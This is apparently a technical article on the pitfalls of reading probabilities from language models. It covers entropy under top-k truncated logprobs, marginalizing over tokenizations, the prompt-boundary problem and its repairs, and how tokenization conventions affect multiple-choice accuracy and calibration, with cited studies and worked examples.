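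Rescaling the visible probabilities to sum to 1 can overstate entropy, instead of understating it, when the visible tokens are not the most probable ones. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D a probability of 0.05 each and "The" 0.80. Rescaling over the letters alone gives an entropy of 2 bits, but the true entropy is 1.12 bits.

Truncation can also change the result of comparing two entropies, since each may be too low by a different amount. Meng and colleagues measure how much a hint reduces a model's entropy on a mathematics problem, and they note that the worst-case error is larger than the typical differences between hints. They therefore checked their rankings of the hints against how much each hint improved accuracy, and found a rank correlation of 0.68.

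### Three ways to handle the tail

Researchers use three simple estimates of entropy. Meng et al. and Shapiro et al. rescale the visible tokens' probabilities and compute H_visible. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) treats all the hidden mass as one extra token. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) sums −p log p over the visible tokens and leaves out the rest.

This table applies each method to the Canberra example, counting "All other answers" as a single token.

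| Estimate | Formula | Bits, top 3 visible | Bits, top 4 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the visible tokens | H_visible | 1.51 | 1.84 |
| Add the tail as one token | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − e log₂ e | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| Leave the tail out | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 1.46 | 1.79 |
| True entropy | all six tokens | 2.21 | 2.21 |

Adding the tail as one token is usually the best choice. It never overstates the entropy, because merging several possibilities into one can't increase it. It is always at least as accurate as leaving the tail out, and at least as accurate as rescaling when the hidden probability e is at most 1/k, where k is the number of visible tokens. When e is large, rescaling can be closer. For example, if 40 tokens are equally likely and 20 are visible, the true entropy is 5.3 bits. Rescaling gives 4.3 bits, and adding the tail as one token gives 3.2.

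Assuming that the hidden mass is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, as *Entropic-Time Inference* (2026) does, gives an upper limit on the entropy. This limit is e log₂(V − k) above the single-token estimate. With four visible tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the entropy in the Canberra example must be between 2.13 and 3.85 bits.

The range is narrower if we measure the uncertainty of the sampler's output rather than that of the model's full distribution. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) considers a sampler that keeps only 50 tokens. If 20 are visible, the sampler can choose from at most 30 others. Spreading a hidden 5% of the probability over those 30 adds at most 0.25 bits, compared with 0.86 bits for the whole vocabulary.

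### How much do the top 20 leave out?

The worst case requires a perfectly flat tail, and real tails are not flat. Shapiro and colleagues measured how much probability the top tokens cover in 12 models. They also trained a small network to detect made-up or faulty answers from the logprobs of one of these models, Llama 3.1-8B, and varied how many logprobs the network received. The last column shows the network's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights faulty and sound answers equally.

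| Visible tokens | Probability covered, 12 models | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 0.593 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.658 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.670 |

Coverage figures like these can hide large differences between positions. Sneiderman generated 140 open-ended texts with 1,000 logprobs per position and found that at about one position in five, more than 1% of the probability fell outside the top 20. As with top-k sampling, the loss tends to be largest where the model is least certain.

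Leaving out the less likely tokens hardly seems to matter for detecting wrong answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recomputed their entropy measures for one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, using the full vocabulary instead of the top 20 tokens. They judged each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a random right one. On three mathematics and science benchmarks, the AUROC typically changed by about 0.002. The largest change was 0.032, and in that case the AUROC was higher with the top 20.

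The likely reason is that the visible and true entropies rise and fall together. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between them when 20 tokens are visible. But the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 10% too low, so this result supports ranking answers by entropy more than it supports the entropy values themselves. A fixed cut-off, such as "flag anything above 1 bit", may need resetting if the interface starts showing five tokens instead of 20.

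Hidden tokens also make it harder to compute the probability of a text that the model did not write. When the model generates text, an API normally returns the logprob of each chosen token, however unlikely it was. For any other text, the chain-rule product is missing a factor whenever a token falls outside the returned list. When Shapiro and colleagues fed Llama 3.1-8B existing answers from other sources, 2.07% of the tokens fell outside the top 19 alternatives. If such tokens occurred independently, about 88% of 100-token texts would contain at least one.

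A longer list would still not show how the alternative answers continue. *Certain but not Probable?* points out that APIs return logprobs only along the sequence the model generated. When the model answers "Sydney", the list may show "Canberra" at 0.30 as an alternative first token, but not what would have followed, which might have been "Canberra, of course" or "Canberra is often confused with Sydney".

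### Why multiple-choice questions suffer less

A multiple-choice question avoids most of these problems. The answer is a single letter, the prompt asks for it directly, and only a few tokens matter. Testers often rescale the probabilities of the letters so that they add up to one, which removes all other tokens from the calculation.

The only remaining error comes from missing letters. If the visible letters have total probability S and the missing ones have total probability m, the rescaled confidence is too high by at most m/(S + m). Suppose A has probability 0.70 and B has 0.20, while C and D are missing and total 0.001. Rescaling over the visible letters gives A a confidence of 0.778, and rescaling over all four gives 0.777.

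Sneiderman found that calibration on multiple-choice questions was the same with five visible tokens as with 99,000. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, which appears to be the paper behind the blog post, reports that truncation changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 0.00006 across four set-ups with self-hosted models, far inside the 0.02 margin set in advance. But for answers of several tokens, the choice of formula for combining the tokens' logprobs changed the ECE by 0.15 to 0.29.

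Yes-or-no verdicts behave in the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested three models on two mathematics benchmarks and found that using only the top 20 or top 40 probabilities, instead of the full distribution, changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001. In the worst of the six combinations of model and benchmark, both verdict tokens were missing from the visible list in only 7 of 4,883 cases.

Answer letters can be missing even from a long list of top tokens, especially when a question has many options. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) requested the top 200 tokens from five small instruction-tuned models. At least one letter was outside the list for 21.4% of questions on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and for 16% on ARC-Challenge, which has four. Each missing letter had a probability of at most 1/201, or about 0.5%, because 200 other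 tokens were at least as likely.

That ceiling on a missing letter's probability is reassuring only if the visible letters have much more probability. If a prompt leads the model to begin with "The" or "Let", all the letters together may total 0.02, and a single missing letter at 0.004 would be a fifth of that. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the visible letters held over 96% of the letters' probability on every dataset. Rescaling the probabilities over the letters mattered far more than the missing letters did, changing the ECE by 0.149 on average.

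## Does one way of splitting a text into tokens carry the whole probability of that text?

Even when every token probability is visible, the chain rule gives the probability of only one token sequence, and most texts can be split into tokens in many ways. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their paper's abstract.

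### How the tokenizer picks one sequence

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Developers build the vocabulary from a large sample of text, starting with single characters as tokens. They find the pair of tokens that most often appears side by side, merge it into a new token, record the merge as a rule, and repeat until the vocabulary is large enough. The tokenizer then splits any new text into characters and repeatedly applies the earliest recorded rule that fits, until none does. The result is called the canonical tokenization of the text.

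*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy vocabulary of a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. With these tokens, "cab" can be split in four ways: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. If the merge rules are a+b, c+a and c+ab, in that order, the tokenizer would start from c/a/b, use the first rule to get c/ab, and use the third to get cab. The second rule would never apply, because the first would already have merged the a into ab.

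The order of the merge rules reflects how common the pairs were, so the resulting split can look odd. Vieira, Liu and colleagues note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into T/hing, although "Th" and "ing" are both tokens. Gemma's tokenizer splits "tongueless" into tong/uel/ess, although it has tokens for "tongue" and "less".

Developers usually tokenize all the training text canonically, so the model never sees Th/ing, but it still gives such splits some probability. The marginal probability of a text x counts them all, by summing over every token sequence v that spells it:

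P(x) = Σᵥ p(v)

The canonical sequence is one term of this sum, so scoring it alone can only make a text look less probable than it is.

### Why the sum is hard to compute

The possible splits of a text form a graph, with a point for each position in the text and an arrow for each token that spells the characters between two positions. Each path from start to end is one split, and working backwards from the end counts the paths without listing them. If each token's probability depended only on the token before it, the same method would quickly find the most likely path. In a language model it depends on all the earlier tokens, so when two paths meet at the same position, the same remaining tokens can have different probabilities on each.

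Geh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any split is more probable than a given threshold is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. They also prove that computing the marginal probability is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proofs turn a logic puzzle into a text. The puzzle is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The text repeats "abc" once for each variable and adds one "d" for each clause. The vocabulary allows only two splits of "abc", a/bc for true and ab/c for false. Geh and colleagues define a model that gives each "d" a probability of 0.9 if the earlier splits satisfy its clause and 0.1 if they do not. Each failed clause makes the probability nine times smaller, so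 one can tell whether the puzzle has a solution from the probability of the most likely split of the whole text. For the sum over all splits, they make the model's probabilities more extreme. Every solution then adds almost the same amount and all the other splits together add almost nothing, so one can work out the number of solutions from the total.

Nobody has trained such a model, and the result concerns the worst case. It shows that no fast method can be exact for every possible model, unless some widely believed conjectures are false. It doesn't show how much probability real models put on other splits.

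### Estimating the sum

One could estimate the marginal probability by letting the model write freely and counting how often the text appears, but most texts would never appear. Importance sampling draws only sequences that spell the text and corrects for having done so. Geh and colleagues use a one-step look-ahead. At each step the software removes every token that does not match the next characters of the text, rescales the rest and draws one. If q(v) is the probability of drawing the split v this way, the estimate from N draws is

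P(x) ≈ (1/N) × Σᵢ p(vᵢ) / q(vᵢ)

This is a form of truncation that keeps only the tokens that fit the text at each step, so p/q for a split is the product of the probability masses kept at each step.

Suppose that "Canberra" has only two splits, Can/berra and C/anberra, and ignore the probability of stopping. The model gives "Can" a probability of 0.32 and then "berra" 0.99. It gives "C" a probability of 0.004 and then "anberra" 0.5. The true sum is 0.3168 + 0.0020 = 0.3188. The look-ahead retains 0.324 at the first step and picks "Can" 98.8% of the time. Each draw that starts with "Can" contributes 0.324 × 0.99 = 0.3208, and each draw that starts with "C" contributes 0.324 × 0.5 = 0.162. The average over draws is 0.3188, which matches the true sum.

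The look-ahead checks whether a token fits, but not whether a likely continuation follows it. A small sample will probably miss a very probable split if its first token is rarely drawn. Chirkova and colleagues had reduced this problem by working roughly a word at a time and scoring up to 128 splits of each word before drawing one.

Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, choose splits without sampling from the model, then have the model score them. They include every split that differs from the canonical one by cutting a single token in two, because they found that these hold much of the non-canonical probability. They also add distinct random splits up to a maximum length. Scoring a known sequence takes one pass through the model, while generating it takes one pass per token. On multiple-choice questions, this method was between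 1.4 and 37 times as fast as importance sampling.

Since the list has no duplicates, its total is a guaranteed lower bound. With the same number of samples, importance sampling gave a figure below that bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and task. An estimator can be right on average and still be too low most of the time if occasional large overestimates offset the underestimates.

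### How much probability do the other splits have?

For a common word, the canonical split holds almost all of the probability. "Tokens" has 52 splits in Llama 2's vocabulary, and the canonical one, Tok/ens, holds 0.996 of the word's probability. But for "tongueless", Gemma gives 0.474 to the canonical split and 0.518 to tongue/less. The most extreme example Geh and colleagues found is the invented word "Hypnopaturist". Its canonical split, Hyp/nop/atu/rist, holds 0.0004 of the probability and Hyp/no/patu/rist holds 0.9948, so the canonical score makes the word look about 2,500 times less probable than it is.

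Longer texts can have the same problem even without strange words. Vieira and colleagues found a WikiText passage about the actor Robert Boulter for which GPT-2 gives the canonical split only 2.7% of the passage's probability. The passage contains several line breaks and a hyphen written as "@-@", which can be grouped into tokens in several plausible ways.

Chirkova and colleagues made the first broad measurements on BPE models, using GPT-2 and the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model BLOOM. They measured how much the log loss per character fell when they replaced the canonical probability with an estimate of the marginal probability.

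| Text | GPT-2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.45% | – |
| Twitter posts | 1.56% | 1.32% |
| White House speeches | 1.99% | 0.23% |
| French | – | 0.10% |
| Urdu | – | 1.00% |
| Basque | – | 1.31% |
| Python code | – | 0.56% |
| C++ code | – | 0.98% |

The gap was largest for languages with little training data and for text unlike that data. Long, rare words also seem to contribute. In Wikipedia text, the sampler chose the canonical split with a probability above 0.999 for about 90% of words. The probability was below 0.5 for 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

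These percentages refer to log loss, so the gap in probability grows with the length of the text. The Wikipedia gap is 0.005 bits per character. At that rate, a 20-character answer is 7% more probable than its canonical tokenization alone, and a 1,000-character text is 32 times as probable.

Other ways of splitting the answers hardly matter for the question about Australia. "Sydney" has a probability of 0.35 and "Canberra" 0.30. If these scores covered only the canonical splits, and Sydney's other splits added nothing, "Canberra" would overtake "Sydney" only if its canonical split held less than about 86% of its total probability. That is very unlikely for a well-known city, but it could happen with the name of an obscure species or a new drug.

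### Why models still write non-canonical text

Geh and colleagues found that the share of fully canonical texts falls as models write more tokens, even though the canonical split is usually dominant. Most of the non-canonical texts were code or text in other languages.

In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had newer models translate short Wikipedia texts. The table shows the share of translations with a non-canonical tokenization.

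| Target language | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Swahili | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |

Chatzi and colleagues also prove that, with BPE and two other common kinds of tokenizer, a sequence that has become non-canonical stays that way whatever tokens follow. Longer texts are therefore more likely to be non-canonical. If each token had a 0.1% chance of breaking the canonical form, about 63% of 1,000-token texts would be non-canonical.

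In practice the slips are not independent. When GPT-4o-mini split a German word in a non-canonical way in a longer translation, in 88% of cases it split the word the same way every later time the word appeared. Larger commercial models have the problem too. For at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts, GPT-5-mini produced the same text twice but used a different number of tokens each time. Customers pay by the token, so they would pay different amounts for identical answers.

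The logprobs an API returns are for the token sequence the model generated. Saving the text, tokenizing it again and scoring it can give a different result, because the tokenizer may split the text differently.

A different split can also change what the model does next. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, randomly split the prompts of six benchmarks in 27 languages without changing the text itself. Average scores fell by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, relative to scores with the canonical split. English scores were comparatively stable, and scores fell more in languages whose words break into more tokens. Random splits are much more fragmented than the non-canonical splits models produce on their own, so these figures probably overstate the effect of an occasional non-canonical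 split.

### Do the other splits contain hidden knowledge?

Geh and colleagues reported a surprising result on multiple-choice questions. The usual method picks the option with the highest canonical probability. They instead scored each option with a mixture:

score = α × canonical + (1 − α) × non-canonical

They rescaled each of the two terms to sum to one over the options, and chose α using separate questions. They tested Llama 2-7B, Gemma-2B and the small model Mamba-130M on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Using an estimate of the marginal probability, with a tuned number of samples, also helped in eight of the nine.

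Splits with almost no probability can improve the answers because the mixture rescales their scores, giving them more weight than they have in the model. At α = 0.5 they get half the weight, even if they hold only 0.4% of the probability. The largest gain from mixing, for Llama 2 on the science benchmark OpenBookQA, came at α = 0.02, where the canonical scores hardly counted. The improvement did not come from calculating the model's probability for each option more accurately.

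The gains from the estimated marginal have a similar explanation. As the number of samples grows, the estimate usually approaches the canonical probability, so most of any advantage should disappear. On OpenBookQA, the best number of samples was seven for Llama 2 and one for Mamba, although some other combinations of model and dataset did best with the maximum of 256. The largest gain was Mamba's on OpenBookQA, from 16.6% to 22.3%. Guessing would score 25% on that dataset's four-option questions, so Mamba could have improved simply because its answers became more random.

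Most of the other gains were around a point or less. Any one of them could be chance, but eight out of nine results in the same direction are harder to dismiss as chance. Averaging could plausibly explain the gains, because two scorers that make partly different mistakes often do better together, even if one is worse than the other. Comparing these gains with those from averaging over something else, such as rewordings of the question, would help test this, but Geh and colleagues did not do so.

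Pohl and colleagues tested the non-canonical splits on their own, with 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and models of up to 27 billion parameters. Canonical scoring was best in 12 of 15 combinations. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 93.4% with canonical splits and 81.1% with a sample of the others. Since 81.1% is far above guessing, the other splits also reflect what the model knows. But the much lower score suggests that they don't reveal knowledge that canonical scoring misses. Pohl and colleagues did not test mixtures, so averaging over splits might still improve results.

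### Removing the other splits

Vieira and colleagues treat the probability on non-canonical sequences as a mistake, since no such sequence can appear in canonically tokenized training text. Their simplest correction is to condition on the output being canonical. This divides the probability of each canonical sequence by Z, the probability that the model writes a canonical sequence, and gives every other sequence zero. All the options for a given prompt share the same Z, so the correction does not change which has the highest canonical score.

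The correction reduces the log loss on canonical text by exactly −log₂ Z bits per text. For Llama 3.1-8B, the estimated reduction was 1.4 bits, from 161.5 to 160.1 on one collection of texts and from 248.2 to 246.8 on another. The improvement is small, but it implies that Z, the probability that the model generates a fully canonical text when started without a prompt, is only about 0.38.

Sampling exactly from the conditioned model is difficult because it requires computing how likely each partial text is to stay canonical. A method that needs less computation removes the tokens that would break the canonical form at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For BPE, it is essentially enough to check each possible next token against the last one. Rescaling at each step changes the relative probabilities of texts, as top-k and nucleus sampling do, but Vieira and colleagues prove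 that the method cannot worsen the fit to canonical sequences. They also built the restriction into GPT-2 and trained it further, so that the model no longer had to learn which splits are canonical. This lowered the log loss by at most 0.3 bits per text compared with training the ordinary model in the same way.

Chatzi and colleagues independently developed the step-by-step method so that identical texts would cost the same. It barely affected quality in their tests. Llama's accuracy on German mathematics problems stayed at 37%, and its German translation score went from 0.72 to 0.70, a difference within the margin of error.

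They also point out a limit of the proofs, which concern the distribution over token sequences, not texts. The proofs guarantee that the restricted model fits at least as well as the original model's canonical scores, but not that it fits as well as the original's marginal probabilities. For "Hypnopaturist", the restriction would discard the split that holds 0.9948 of the probability and keep the one that holds 0.0004. That may be reasonable when building a new text generator. But the probability that the original model writes the word is the sum over all its splits, so anyone measuring how probable the original model makes a text should estimate that sum.

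## How does a token boundary change the probability of what comes next?

The canonical split of a text usually holds nearly all of the text's probability if the text is finished, but it may hold almost none if the text is a prompt that ends partway through what would have been a single longer token. Ending a prompt there can change the probability of the next word by a factor of more than a million.

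*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with GPT-2. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt ends with a space, the token "one" gets only 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most likely continuation starts with "ills of the world". This happens because GPT-2's tokenizer attaches each space to the word after it, so a separate space token almost never came before "one" in the training text.

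### A two-letter example

*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) isolates the problem with a Markov chain, a random source that here produces only As and Bs, with each letter depending only on the one before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every text begins with A, and an A is followed by another A 60% of the time and by B 40% of the time. The vocabulary has three tokens, AA, A and B, and the tokenizer turns two As in a row into AA wherever it can.

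A tokenizer that merges two adjacent As into one token splits "AB" into A/B and "AAB" into AA/B. The token A therefore appears only before B, because the tokenizer would have merged it with a following A. A model that has learned the tokenized text perfectly gives B a probability of 1 after the token A, although B follows the letter A only 40% of the time.

The letter A and the token A carry different information. Of the texts that begin with the letter A, 60% begin with the token AA and 40% with the token A, so giving the model the token A rules out the texts that begin with AA. The prompt "AA" does not cause this problem. After the token AA, the next token is AA with probability 0.36, A with 0.24 and B with 0.40, so the next letter is A with the correct probability, 0.60.

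Phan and colleagues call this mismatch tokenization bias. It occurs when the probability of the next character given the text differs from the total probability, given the prompt's tokens, of all tokens that start with that character. More training data cannot remove it, because a probability of zero for another A is correct for the tokenized text. They also trained a small transformer on a more complicated two-letter source. The transformer's next-token probabilities gave badly wrong estimates of the next letter's probability, but the correct values could be calculated from the same model.

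Real models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, but they can come close. Hayase, Liu and colleagues call the effect the prompt boundary problem in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2026). The small open model OLMo2-1B gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, which is 60 times lower even though the prompt now includes the first three letters of the word.

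### Which prompts are affected?

The definition of the problem in *Are you going to finish that? (2026)* suggests a simple check, which is to tokenize the prompt and continuation together and compare the result with the tokens they produce separately. If a token in the joint version crosses the boundary, the prompt has cut that token in two. In languages that put spaces between words, a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space normally avoids this.

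That rule fails in Chinese and Japanese, where a token can span several words with no space between them. Hayase and colleagues say it also fails with tokenizers that have multi-word tokens, code editors that request a completion in the middle of a variable name, and software that forces a model's output into a fixed format.

Chat formats give some protection, because a special token separates the user's message from the reply and no ordinary token can cross it. But if a tester writes the start of the reply, such as "Answer: ", and then reads the next-token probabilities, this creates a new boundary that may be in the wrong place.

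### Repairing the boundary

The simplest repair, token healing, removes the prompt's last token and makes the model choose a new one that begins with the removed characters. In the proverb, this removes the separate space and lets the model choose " one". Token healing can fail when the problem extends back more than one token. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes "l" but keeps " wor", so the model still cannot write the token " world". The most likely next token starting with "l" is "l" itself, and the text ends up as "Hello, worlwide".

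A correct method has to condition on the text of the prompt. In principle, one could let the model write texts from scratch, keep those that begin with the prompt, and see how they continue. Since hardly any would begin with it, Vieira and colleagues instead use what they call a covering. This is the set of all token sequences that spell the prompt, where the last token starts inside the prompt but may run past its end. Every tokenized text that begins with the prompt starts with exactly one of these sequences, so their probabilities can be added:

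P(text begins with s) = Σ P(c), summed over every sequence c in the covering of s

The probability of the next character x is then

P(x | s) = P(text begins with sx) / P(text begins with s)

In the two-letter example, the covering of "A" consists of AA and A, whose probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, sum to 1. In the covering of "AA", only the token AA has nonzero probability, which is 0.6. The probability of a second A is therefore 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, which is correct.

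For "Hello, worl", GPT-2's covering has 36,608 sequences, but the sequence Hello/,/ world has 98.2% of the probability. No sequence that stops exactly at the "l" has more than 0.002%. Tokenizing the prompt as it stands therefore excludes almost all of the relevant probability.

A covering can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Vieira and colleagues make the calculation practical by keeping only the K most probable groups of sequences after each character, where the sequences in a group differ only in their unfinished last token. The result approximates a character-level model, and a small K is enough. For Llama 3.1-8B, K = 8 gave nearly the same next-byte probabilities as K = 128 and processed 27 bytes per second instead of 3. (A byte is one letter in English, while a Chinese character typically takes three.)

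Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, shorten the list by treating non-canonical sequences as impossible. Their method works backwards from the end of the prompt:

1. Choose a place where the last token might start.
2. Tokenize everything before that place in the canonical way.
3. Find every token that begins with the remaining characters, and discard any that would make the sequence non-canonical.
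4. Repeat for the other possible starting places and add up the probabilities.

After this first search, each new byte needs only a fixed number of model runs. But a token usually contains several bytes, so generating text byte by byte is slower than ordinary sampling. The method also uses a lot of memory. When *TokSuite (2025)* applied it to a model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, 40 test examples took several hours, compared with a few minutes for a standard evaluation.

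Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, reduces the computation required. A byte-pair tokenizer needs to look only a limited distance ahead to determine each token, so all but the last part of the prompt has a single possible tokenization. The remaining possibilities form a small tree, and grouping its branches by their next byte gives a byte-level distribution. If the aim is just to continue the prompt, it takes less computation to draw one branch at random, in proportion to its probability, and return to ordinary token sampling, since the correction then has to be made only once.

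On random 100-character excerpts, a model without any repair processed 23.5 tokens on average. ByteSampler added 0.7 tokens and Phan and colleagues' method added 2.1, with earlier computations saved for reuse. Running the model on the full covering would have taken about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

### How well do the repairs work?

Hayase and colleagues cut documents at random characters and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character in English and Qwen3-1.7B in Chinese. The table also shows how many extra tokens each method processed per prediction.

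| Method | English accuracy | Extra tokens | Chinese accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 29.5% | 0 | 32.8% | 0 |
| Back up 1 token (token healing) | 71.6% | 0.43 | 49.2% | 1.82 |
| Back up 2 tokens | 76.3% | 0.53 | 49.6% | 2.98 |
| Back up 4 tokens | 75.4% | 1.08 | 49.0% | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 1.72 | 52.7% | 1.60 |

Token healing recovers most of the lost accuracy. Removing more tokens from the end of the prompt eventually lowers accuracy, and Hayase and colleagues suspect this is because the model often rewrites the removed text with an unusual split into tokens.

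Random cuts are a severe test, since most land in the middle of an English word. But Phan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more practical task, filling gaps in Python programs with CodeLlama-7B. When the prompt could end in the middle of a token, the model's first choice passed 45.0% of the tests with ordinary token sampling and 63.9% with byte-level sampling. Two methods based on backing up reached about 63%.

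When the boundary is already in the right place, using byte-level instead of token-level probabilities makes little difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Phan and colleagues measured 62.1% accuracy for Mistral 7B with both. Llama 2-7B scored 45.4% with token-level probabilities and 45.7% with byte-level ones.

The exact methods also keep the model's overall ability to predict text. In the English test, OLMo2's ordinary next-token predictions had a log loss of 0.85 bits per character, and ByteSampler's next-character predictions had a loss of 0.87, compared with 6.94 without a repair.

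However, "exact" has two meanings here. The full covering preserves the model's whole distribution over texts, including the probability it gives to non-canonical splits. The methods of Phan and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues preserve only the canonical part. The difference is usually small, but on 4,000 bytes of WikiText, Vieira and colleagues found that their character-level method reduced Llama 3.1-8B's log loss by 19%, from 0.66 bits per byte with canonical scoring to 0.53. Chirkova and colleagues measured only 0.45% for GPT-2 on Wikipedia. WikiText's odd formatting may explain part of the gap, and the sample is very short.

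### The probability of a word

Tokenizers like GPT-2's also make it harder to calculate the probability of a single word. The token " mark" includes the space before the word but doesn't show where the word ends, so its probability after "She saw the" can include texts that continue with "er" or "ing".

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found that many recent linguistic studies had overlooked this. The studies multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens and took the product as the probability of the word. That works if tokens mark the ends of words. With leading spaces, we know that a word has ended only when the next token begins a new word or the text stops. Calling this event N, the corrected formula is

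P(word | context) = P(word's tokens | context) × P(N | context and word) / P(N | context)

The numerator is the probability that the word ends there. The denominator is needed because the context consists of complete words, so "the" can't be the start of a longer one. Suppose " mark" has probability 0.02 after "She saw the", and a new word or the end of the text follows with probability 0.7 after "mark" and 0.98 after "the". The probability of the word "mark" is then 0.02 × 0.7 / 0.98, or about 0.014. All the numbers come from the same model run, so the correction takes almost no extra compute.

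Over a whole sentence the corrections mostly cancel, because each word's numerator is the next word's denominator. The uncorrected method therefore gets the sentence's probability about right, but it counts the probability that each word ends as part of the next word's probability. The error for a single word should be small when longer words that begin with it have their own tokens. If " marker" is a token, for example, " mark" followed by "er" is non-canonical and has very little probability.

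Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier studies that used a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, to predict how long people take to read it. The correction improved the predictions slightly. The improvement was rarely significant for a single model, but it was significant on each of four English datasets when all 11 models were taken together. The main conclusions of the earlier studies did not change.

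For a complete answer such as "Canberra", the probability of stopping plays the same role as N.

### The space before an answer letter

Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters. Some testers add a space after the colon and look up the token "D", while others leave the space out and look up " D", which is a different token. *Mind the Gap (2025)* compares the two conventions on 15 open models.

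The bare letter "D" is the same token that labels the option in the question, which might make it easier for the model to match the two. But the tokenizer would normally join the space to the letter, so the model would have seen " D" after "Answer:" in training.

On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, putting the space in the same token as the answer letter raised accuracy for all 15 models, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell for 12. This table shows eight of the models, with accuracy in percent and ECE in percentage points.

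| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | ECE, "D" | ECE, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.28 | 68.73 | 4.19 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
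| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | 57.77 | 20.34 | 20.36 |

Changing the convention also changes the top-ranked model, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the bare letter to Qwen 2.5 72B with the space attached. The gains on MMLU were at most 2.5 percentage points, but on one of five other datasets Qwen 2.5 72B improved by 11.7 points, from 63.3% to 75.0%.

Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B support the idea that the token boundary is responsible. When the options had numbers instead of letters, the two conventions gave identical results, because Llama's tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. Adding a space before each letter in the list of options did not remove the advantage of " D". The advantage also held in five other languages and was largest in Chinese, where accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.9%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gain was still 1.9 points. When the model reasoned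 step by step before answering, the gain was only 0.5 points and no longer significant, although the ECE still fell from 6.36 to 3.75.

A misplaced space removed nearly all of the probability GPT-2 gave to "one" in the proverb, but these models lost little accuracy, probably because the test compares only the option letters. If the bad boundary makes all four letters a thousand times less likely, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one hides that loss and leaves only the differences between the letters.

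### What is a confidence worth if a space can change it?

The two conventions can give different confidences for the same answer to the same question because they use different token sequences, only one of which resembles the training text. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model has no definite confidence.

At the level of text, the disagreement disappears. By the chain rule,

P(" D" | "Answer:") = P(" " | "Answer:") × P("D" | "Answer: ")

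The first factor on the right is the same for every option letter, so it cancels when a tester rescales the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. A method that conditions correctly on text therefore gives the same confidence wherever the prompt ends. The difference between the two conventions is a measurement error, which a tester can avoid by checking that tokenizing the prompt and answer together gives the same tokens as tokenizing them separately.

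Even with the space correctly attached, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied between 62.85% and 63.95% when *Mind the Gap* reordered the options. Reordering changes the text itself, so correcting the tokenization cannot remove this variation.

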